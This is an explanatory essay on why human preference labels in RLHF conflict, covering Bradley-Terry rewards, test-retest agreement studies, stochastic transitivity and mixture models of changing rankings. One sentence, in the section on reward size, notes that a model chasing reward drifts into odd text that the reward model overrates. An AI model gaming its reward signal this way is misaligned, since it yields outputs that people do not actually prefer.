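# Inconsistent Human Preference Labels: Noise, Indifference or Hidden Heterogeneity

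## What is an inconsistent label, and why does its cause matter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People called labelers, or annotators, compare responses that the model has written, and each recorded choice is a label. A second model learns from these labels to give any response a numerical score, called a reward. Further training pushes the language model towards responses with high rewards.

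Preference labels are often inconsistent, meaning that no single ranking of the responses agrees with all of them. For example, two labelers may choose differently between the same two responses, or one labeler may pick response A on Monday and response B on Thursday. A labeler may have made a mistake or had no preference, or the labelers may want different things. These causes need different remedies, but the usual way of computing rewards uses only how often each response won.

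### From comparisons to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a three-step recipe that became standard. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs to train a reward model. Finally, the language model generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

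A single label contains very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The label records that the labeler preferred the second answer, but not how strongly or whether the correct name or the caution decided the choice.

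In many projects the labeler must also pick a winner (forced choice). Early RLHF was more permissive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and let them answer that the two clips were equally good or could not be compared. The researchers counted an "equally good" answer as half a vote for each clip and left out the incomparable pairs. The InstructGPT interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties and trained their reward model only on comparisons with a winner.

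To get from wins and losses to rewards, developers use the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to estimate playing strengths, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. The probability that a labeler chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

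P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards one as A's reward pulls ahead. Turned round, the same formula gives the reward difference as the log odds of the choice:

r(A) − r(B) = ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)]

Suppose A wins n times and B wins m times. Fitting the model to this pair means finding the reward difference d, A's reward minus B's, that makes those results most probable. At that d, the predicted share of wins for A equals the observed share, n / (n + m), so d = ln(n/m). Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the predictions, so comparisons can determine differences between rewards but not their absolute level.

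A real reward model is a neural network that scores millions of responses with shared parameters. It has the same target but will not match every pair exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that standard training fits the rewards whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the observed ones, averaged over the pairs people compared.

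### Reversals, disagreements and cycles

The simplest kind of inconsistency occurs when a person reverses an earlier answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, a share known as the test-retest agreement. The sample is tiny, but choosing at random both times would produce only about 50% agreement.

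Two people can also disagree with each other. Inter-labeler agreement among the InstructGPT labelers was 72.6%, even though OpenAI had picked them partly because their rankings matched those of its researchers. Misunderstood instructions do not explain all such disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent, especially when the outputs they compared were similar.

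Labels can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of rewards fits a cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the condition that reward differences around any loop of responses must add up to zero, and in a cycle they do not. One confused person can produce a cycle, but so can three people who each have a consistent ranking. If their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century.

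The same kind of inconsistency can have different causes. A person who reverses their choice after three days may have been inattentive on one of the two days, may have chosen at random both times, or may have changed what they wanted.

### Noise, indifference and hidden heterogeneity

On the noise reading, the labeler has a preference, but the recorded label sometimes fails to match it because the labeler misread a sentence, hurried, or hit the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues built such slips into their model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people still make some errors however far apart the options are. The Bradley-Terry formula can also be derived from noise. If a random disturbance from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, shifts the perceived value of each response, and the labeler picks whichever then looks better, the formula follows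 exactly. Errors of this second kind become rarer as the gap between the responses widens, which would justify treating a lopsided vote as a sign of a large gap.

On the indifference reading, the labeler has no preference between the two responses but picks one because the form requires a choice. Survey researchers know this problem well. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and argue that some RLHF labels are also close to random, especially on value-laden or unfamiliar questions. They grant that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably rest on stable preferences.

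If the cause is hidden heterogeneity, the conflicting labels reflect real preferences, held by different people or by one person at different times. The heterogeneity is hidden because the data do not show which group or state of mind each label came from. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity in the text, differences of interpretation and differences in values among the sources of disagreement, and notes that standard RLHF still fits a single reward to everyone's pooled judgments.

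The categories are not always easy to separate. Ghafouri and colleagues describe labelers who are asked which response is more "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answer if asked again, so repeating the question would not reveal the ambiguity. By the definitions above, this is heterogeneity, because the labels report real and different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues would instead call this a flaw in the question, and would rewrite the instructions before building anything to serve two groups.

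### One split, three stories

Suppose 100 labelers each compare responses A and B once and must pick one. Seventy pick A and thirty pick B. Each of the following three populations would produce this split on average.

| Story | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B | Slip rate | Expected labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: noise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70 |
| Two: indifference | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40 + 30 = 70 |
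| Three: hidden heterogeneity | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 70 |

In the first story, everybody prefers A, but three labels in ten are mistakes. In the second, 40 people prefer A and the other 60 toss a fair coin, so 30 of them choose A and 30 choose B. In the third, 70 people firmly prefer A, 30 firmly prefer B, and nobody errs or guesses.

The fitted reward difference is the same in every case, ln(70/30), or about 0.85. More labels would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish between the explanations, because the formula uses only the choice frequency. Pukdee and colleagues note more generally that comparison data of this kind encode the probability of each choice, regardless of the process that produced it.

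The causes can also operate together. Suppose 65% of people prefer A, 15% prefer B and 20% have no preference. If those with a preference choose the wrong option one time in ten, and those without one choose at random with equal odds, A's expected share is again 70%, with 58.5 percentage points from its supporters, 1.5 from mistakes by B's supporters and 10 from people with no preference.

The stories differ in how people would fare if the model always gave A. In story one, everyone would get the response they prefer. In story two, 40 people would, and the other 60 would lose nothing. In story three, 30 people would always get the response they firmly reject.

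### Why the size of a reward matters

Under all three explanations, most labels favour A, so the reward difference is positive. But RLHF uses the size of that difference as well as its sign, so the cause of the inconsistency can still matter to a developer.

The reason lies in the last step of training. A model that chases reward without restraint drifts into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number called beta times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training thus seeks the highest value of

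average reward − beta × divergence from the original model

For a fixed prompt, calculus gives the best possible policy, a policy being the set of probabilities with which the model produces each response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. At the optimum, r(y) − beta × ln[new probability of y / original probability of y] must come to the same constant for every response y. If it did not, moving a little probability from one response to another would raise the total. The new probability of y is therefore proportional to its original probability times exp(r(y)/beta). Dividing the expression for A by the expression for B removes the constant:

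new odds of A against B = original odds × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / beta)

Suppose the original model produces A and B equally often, and the fitted difference is 0.85. With beta at 1, the ideal policy favors A by 7 to 3, which matches the split among the labelers. With beta at 0.5, the odds rise to about 5.4 to 1. At 0.1 they are nearly 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never produces B. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, which multiplies the original odds by 7/3 to the fiftieth power, a number with nineteen digits. That figure shows how much a modest-looking difference can shift the odds, but it isn't a forecast, because real training stops well short of the ideal policy and the original odds between two long texts can also be extreme.

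Votes of 55 to 45 and 90 to 10 both put A ahead, but with beta at 0.5, the first multiplies A's odds by about 1.5 and the second by 81. Whether that difference makes sense depends on what caused the votes. If the lopsided vote reflects a larger gap in quality, the developer wants the larger increase. If the labelers on that pair were merely more attentive, or fewer of them chose at random, the reward scale reflects something other than quality.

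The same issue arises without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The paper derives the method by substituting the policy formula into the Bradley-Terry formula, so choice frequencies determine how strongly training pushes the model.

### What each reading recommends

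If the conflict is noise, the developer should average the error out by collecting more labels per pair, giving careful labelers more weight, and treating the 30 votes for B as mistakes about a question on which everyone agrees. Dropping unreliable labelers is a common shortcut. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, though the flips alone do not prove that the new verdicts were better.

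If labels conflict because labelers are indifferent, the remedy is to let them record a tie. With that option, the labelers in story two would return 40 votes for A, none for B and 60 ties, instead of 70 votes for A and 30 for B. Versions of the Bradley-Terry model that accept ties have existed since the late 1960s.

When the cause is hidden heterogeneity, a developer needs a model that represents the groups, either with a separate reward for each or with rewards fitted to individual users. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of Bradley-Terry models for such groups, and warn that they are notoriously hard to analyse. The developer also needs a reason to choose this remedy over the others, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot provide one.

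Even a developer who knew that story three was true would have to decide what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that when labelers apply the designers' standards to new cases on their behalf, their disagreement can reasonably be treated as statistical noise. The 30 votes for B are then errors, even if they were sincere. If the aim is instead to learn what a community accepts, the 70–30 split is the finding, and the reward model should preserve it.

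## How often do people contradict their own earlier judgments?

A single vote from each labeler cannot show why they disagreed. Asking the same people the same question again gives some of that information, but researchers seldom do it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that report how often annotators agree with themselves. More than half of the 56 deal with machine translation. Those that gave a reason for repeating questions usually cited quality control, and none suggested that a changed answer might be informative.

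### The same items two weeks later

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test. They asked 30 crowdworkers in the United States, all native English speakers, to label 50 short texts for each of four tasks. Two weeks later they asked them to label the same 200 items again. Sixteen people finished both rounds, which gives 3,200 pairs of labels.

| Task | Possible labels | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
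|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People changed about one answer in four. Someone who picked each label with equal probability would repeat half their answers with two labels and a third with three, so the 72.6% in the third row is further above chance than the 74.4% in the first.

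The researchers deliberately picked items on which earlier labelers had disagreed. This lowers the figures in both columns, so the 74.2% applies to contested cases, and a typical batch of labeling work would probably score higher. None of the tasks involved stating a preference, either.

In the table, labels from two different people disagreed on 33.3% of items, and labels from the same person at different times disagreed on 25.8%. The two rates would be equal if everyone had the same odds of giving each answer to an item and answered afresh each time. Lasting differences between people push the second rate below the first, and so does remembering one's earlier answer. On these texts, people's inconsistency with themselves is large enough to account for most of the disagreement between them.

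The inconsistency was spread across workers rather than caused by a few careless ones. Individual self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 items per person, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points even if everyone were equally reliable. An earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers, on the same recruitment platform and over a similar interval, found self-agreement of 74.5%.

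### Agreement within and between people

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using the two kinds of agreement together to diagnose why labels vary. Their matrix sorts items into four cells. The percentages are each cell's share of the 200 items.

| | Low agreement between people | High agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-agreement** | Subjective: people hold different, stable views (14.5%) | Straightforward (40.0%) |
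| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor work (36.5%) | Systematic errors, or values that shifted across the population (9.0%) |

An item would fall in the top left cell if people wanted different things and each person's preference stayed the same. Slips, guesses by people with no preference, and real changes of mind all lower self-agreement, so readers cannot use the matrix to tell them apart, even in principle.

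To check the scheme, two postdoctoral researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and settled disagreements with a third researcher. Self-agreement did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.26), although the scheme predicts higher self-agreement on subjective items than on ambiguous ones.

One reason may be that the experts' marks were unreliable. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, the two experts reached 0.47 on whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.26 on offensiveness, 0.11 on sentiment and 0.02 on reference. The item scores were also imprecise, because each item's self-agreement rests on 16 people. That implies a standard error of about 11 points, when the standard deviation across items was only 16. Choosing contested items also left fewer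 easy cases to compare them with.

The matrix remains unproven, but this test was too weak to refute it. The trained experts could not reliably tell from an item's content why people's answers to it varied, which matters for other research as well.

### Preferences between AI responses

The repeat data in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are closer to RLHF, because the participants chose between AI responses. Each compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to notes about their life and one without. They could call either response much better or slightly better than the other, or say that the two were about the same, which makes a scale of five steps. The repeats from the ten people who returned after three days can be divided by the strength of the first answer:

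| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals were calculated here by Wilson's method, which assumes the 75 comparisons are independent. The comparisons came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

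Participants stuck to strong preferences more often than to weak ones, as one would expect, but the sample is too small to distinguish the 15-point gap from chance. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6 to +36 points, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.2.

The scoring rule would also produce lower agreement for weak preferences than for strong ones, even if ratings shifted equally in both groups. All 75 comparisons began with a preference for one response, and a repeat counted as agreement only if the participant preferred that response again, so a move to "about the same" counted as a failure. Someone who first said "slightly better" had to move only one step along the scale to fail, while someone who said "much better" had to move two. The published counts do not separate moves to "about the same" from outright reversals, so it is unknown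 how much of the 32% that failed were reversals.

The middle option also changes the benchmark for chance. Across the study, participants answered "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments. Someone who ignored the responses in the second session, but used the middle option that often, would choose the original side again about 41% of the time, compared with 50% in a forced choice. The overall figure of 68.0% is well above both benchmarks, but the interval for slight preferences includes both.

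These pairs may also have been easier to judge than most. For each participant, an AI model screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences, so choices between more typical responses could be less stable. The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs because those labels looked more consistent than those for weaker preferences. That is a reasonable guess, but 75 repeats are weak evidence for it.

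### Conflicting scores in existing datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets that others had collected. In PRISM, people scored AI responses during their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By that standard, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

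Neither percentage is a test-retest figure. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the labeler scored two different texts, so the difference in scores may not be a contradiction.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers judged that four of the pairs differed in real harm. One of those four pairs a question about how a school records grades with one about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7% by more than 30.

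The pattern differed even among those three pairs. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the view of the group as a whole. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of people scored them more than 30 points apart, because individuals moved in both directions and their differences largely cancelled out in the average.

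#### Why PRISM has two very different rates

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM labeler was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, compared with an overall rate of 19.9%. The two figures can differ this much because people with more pairs count for more in the overall rate, while the median counts each person equally. For example, if one labeler has 9 conflicts in 90 pairs and two others each have 3 conflicts in 5 pairs, the overall rate is 15% (15 out of 100), but the median labeler's rate is 60%.

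A simpler and more likely explanation is that the 56.4% median describes a larger pool of pairs. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity threshold but lists 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent, which is close to the median. If so, the two rates come from different sets of pairs, and the claim that a typical labeler contradicts themselves more than half the time depends on what the larger pool contains.

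The share of pairs counted as inconsistent also depends on the cutoff. Among about 60,000 PRISM pairs, 54.0% were inconsistent under the fixed 15-point rule. Requiring a gap of two standard deviations instead, measured from each labeler's own score differences, reduced the share to 21.2%.

#### The 44 identical repeats

The paper's clearest examples are 44 cases in which one person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The gaps averaged 35 points, and the largest was 90. One labeler scored an ordinary friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

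Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the labeler having no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences the labeler had made up on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to confusion or inattention. In one of these, the model had only repeated the user's question, and the labeler scored it 47 one time and 1 another. They interpreted the last case as a real but unsettled view.

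These proportions apply only to large contradictions. The sample excludes repeats with scores less than 15 points apart, and without a count of those, nobody can calculate how often PRISM labelers were consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common each class is among consistent answers.

The classes also depend on how the researchers read each exchange. They assigned a case to the "no preference" class when they could think of no plausible preference about it. This class included all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, and seven of the eight factual ones. The coding rules made this pattern almost inevitable, though the researchers treat it as evidence that the classes capture something real. A labeler who rated a greeting carelessly would be put in the same class as one who had no view of it. PRISM users also rated responses during a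 conversation, and a reply that suits one conversation may not suit another. The validation by Abercrombie and colleagues failed, so there is little reason to trust content alone as a guide to the cause of an inconsistency.

#### The harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that filtering out inconsistent labelers flipped the harm verdicts for 18.6% of prompts also comes from PluriHarms. For this analysis, they sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided that by the variation expected in a random set of the same person's ratings. This measure does not compare answers to repeated questions. Erratic scoring raises the ratio, but so does noticing that some prompts on a theme are much worse than others.

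To test the effect of filtering labelers by consistency, the researchers simulated panels of five who decided by majority vote whether each prompt's harm rating exceeded 50. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of the labelers reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper does not give the number of prompts behind the 18.6%. Small panels will split differently on close calls however a researcher picks them, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of these differences inconsistency caused.

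The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Across labelers, the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments and so is not just random noise.

The scale's upper limit could produce part of this link. Suppose one labeler gives five dangerous prompts on a theme scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter labeler would score each one 30 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so the scores become 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance drops from 250 to 80, and the stricter labeler looks more consistent without judging any more carefully. Dividing by the labeler's overall variation corrects for this only partly, because their scores for milder prompts still have room to spread out. Restricting the analysis to prompts with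 mid-scale ratings would help show how much of the correlation remains.

### Repeated choices between gambles

Ambiguous wording can explain some changes of mind about texts, but it is a less convincing explanation for gambles, which state their prizes and odds outright. Decision scientists have been asking people to repeat such choices since the middle of the last century. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee (1951) offered students and National Guardsmen the same small bets for real money many times. Acceptance rose gradually with the prize, and over a range of prizes people took a bet on some occasions and turned it down on others. A person with a fixed threshold would always refuse a bet below a certain prize and always accept it above.

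A person's reversal rate therefore varies from one choice to another. If someone accepts a bet 90% of the time, two independent answers will differ 18% of the time. For a bet they accept half the time, the answers will differ 50% of the time.

John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people to choose between the same 100 pairs of gambles in two separate sessions (*Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, 1994). About a quarter of the choices changed, even though participants could say that they had no preference. That is close to the rate at which labelers changed their answers in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, but the match means little because reversal rates depend on the questions as well as the people. Researchers can raise the rate by choosing options that are closer together, or lower it by choosing options that are further apart.

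### Time, memory and the way of counting

The interval between sessions also affects how consistent people are. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies that varied it. In one, people matched words in a text with words in its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the delay grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, ratings on a scale became less consistent as the delay grew from a few minutes to a few days.

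Labelers may repeat an earlier answer because they remember it, which raises measured agreement. Suppose a labeler would repeat 70% of their answers if they judged every item afresh, but remembers and copies the first answer on 30% of items. Measured agreement is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79%. A longer delay reduces copying but also gives people time to change their views, so a fall in agreement over time could come from either process. No interval eliminates both. Even so, most of the papers in the review that gave enough detail repeated items within a single session, where memory has its strongest effect.

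Some studies do find high stability. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. They rated overall similarity first, then similarity of meaning and of form a day later. Each person saw three pairs a second time with the two responses swapped, which gave 24 repeats for each kind of rating. The second rating matched the first exactly in 16 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point.

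The measured consistency depends on how agreement is counted. Ratings of overall similarity were 67% consistent when only exact matches counted, about the same as the preferences in the memory study, and 100% consistent when a one-point change was allowed. The conditions also favoured consistency. Judging how alike two texts are is a different task from deciding which one to prefer, and a pair could reappear after as few as 12 other items.

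A person can label consistently and still disagree with others. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark individual uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. In one set of items, an annotator gave the same label to all ten hidden repeats, but the two annotators seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. Differing but settled tastes would produce this pattern, although a perfect score on ten repeats is also compatible with a long-run self-agreement rate of about 70%.

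*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on one expert's consistency over much longer intervals. Using a scheme of their own, the expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as disruption or return. They did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between readings. Cohen's kappa between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions. Both ranges come from the same readings, so the delay cannot explain the difference. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same function one step earlier or later than before, which suggests a shifting interpretation more than careless labeling.

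AI models used as judges, which keep no memory between separate calls, also contradict themselves. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older, small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of closely matched responses 50 times each, shuffling the order of the responses. On average, 13.3% of one model's verdicts and 13.9% of the other's differed from that model's majority verdict on the same pair. These "flip rates" understate test-retest disagreement. For a pair with a flip rate of 14% and no ties, two randomly chosen runs would differ about 24% of the time.

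## Do cycles in choices show that a person has no stable ranking?

People who change a quarter of their answers will sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A by accident. The same answers could come from someone whose preferences really are cyclic, and no set of rewards can represent those preferences. Psychologists and economists have tried to tell these cases apart since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles.

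Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Theories that give each option a numerical value depend on this rule, because numerical order is always transitive. But the rule is about preferences, which nobody can observe directly, and it doesn't account for someone who picks A over B on 13 occasions out of 20.

### Why a single cycle proves little

Suppose a labeler has a stable ranking of A above B above C, but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The answers form a cycle if the labeler gets only A against C wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or gets only the other two comparisons wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e), which is 9% for an error rate of 10% and about 19% for an error rate of 25%. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would produce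 a cycle 25% of the time.

The number of cycles in a person's choices doesn't show how far those choices are from a stable ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine someone choosing between items numbered 0 to 101 who prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is that they prefer item 0 to item 2, their choices contain one cycle, but if they prefer item 0 to item 101, their choices contain 100. In either case, changing that one answer would remove every cycle.

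The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce divided the problem into two tasks, first restating transitivity as a claim about choice probabilities and then testing that claim with suitable statistics. A technical companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), argues that earlier research on intransitive preferences had not accomplished both.

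### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose a labeler picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. How often must they pick A over C? Researchers have proposed three answers:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires at least 50%.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity** requires at least 60%, the smaller of the two rates.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires at least 80%, the larger of the two.

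Each condition applies whenever the first two rates are 50% or more.

The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong form. Its reward differences add up:

r(A) − r(C) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)]

If A wins at least half the time against B, and B against C, neither reward difference is negative, so their sum, the difference between A and C, is at least as large as either one. A larger reward difference means a higher choice probability, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. In the model, odds multiply when reward differences add, so odds of 1.5 and 4 for the first two pairs give odds of 6 for A over C, and the labeler should pick A 86% of the time.

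People can break the strong form without any cycle. Suppose response A is response B with a typo corrected, and 99% of choices favour A over B. Response C is quite different but of similar quality, and loses to B 55% of the time. Correcting one typo hardly matters when comparing such different responses, so A might beat C only 56% of the time. That violates the strong form, which requires at least 99%, but satisfies the moderate form, which requires at least 55%. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models in which similar options are easier to compare, and proves that moderate transitivity is the only testable restriction these models place on choice probabilities.

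The weak form matters most for the noise reading. If someone has one fixed ranking and slips less than half the time on every pair, then over enough repetitions most of their answers on each pair will agree with the ranking, so the majorities cannot form a cycle. A violation of weak stochastic transitivity that is too large to be chance in a small sample would therefore rule out a single ranking with occasional slips.

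### Tversky's five gambles

The best-known search for such violations is Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He designed five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge.

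Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles in the series and pick the larger prize. When gambles were far apart, he expected these people to find the difference too obvious to ignore and pick the better chance of winning. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a. Such a person has no ranking of the gambles, even though the rule is stable.

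He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. They could not report a tie. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

The first participant picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight participants had majority choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them in Tversky's test. One participant later described using almost exactly the predicted rule. When they were told about transitivity, the participants were nearly certain that their own preferences obeyed it.

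Fewer students showed the predicted pattern when Tversky spaced the gambles differently. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he shrank the steps in the prize. An experiment like this can show that cycles occur, but not how common they are in other choices.

Forced choice can also produce cycles when a person is indifferent. If someone has no preference among five options and tosses a coin every time, their majority choices are equally likely to form any of 1,024 patterns, leaving ties aside. Only 120 of these correspond to a ranking, so the majorities will contain a cycle 88% of the time. Asking each question more often doesn't lower that figure, though it brings the choice rates closer to 50%. Tversky answered that random choices would have produced violations in both directions, whereas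 all the violations he observed went in the direction he had predicted.

Tversky used a standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong for conditions stated as inequalities. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the test with the correct distribution and found a significant violation for only one person. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

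### An advisor with three rankings

Even a well-established cycle could come from a person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a doctoral student, Jim, who meets his advisor three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni center over the library in 20 of 30 offers, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. Jim starts to doubt that she is rational. But she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day.

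| Day | Places from nearest to furthest | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, two thirds | B, two thirds | C, two thirds |

The advisor has a complete ranking every day and follows it without error. Her choices form a cycle only when Jim combines them across days, so this is a case of hidden heterogeneity within one person. Regenwetter and colleagues represent it with a mixture model, in which a person has some chance of being in each of several states of mind, each with its own ranking. The probability of choosing A over B is then the total probability of the states that rank A above B.

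This model allows majority cycles, but it rules out some choice rates whose majorities contain no cycle. Another student, Bob, has an advisor who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, so weak stochastic transitivity holds, but no mixture of rankings could produce these rates.

To see why, suppose that Bob's advisor always follows the ranking he has that day. He ranks B above A on 10% of days and C above B on 10% of days, so at most 20% of days include either ranking. On all other days, he ranks A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. He should then choose A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%.

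The same argument works for any rates. A ranks above B, and B above C, in at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1 of the states, and A must rank above C in all of those. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

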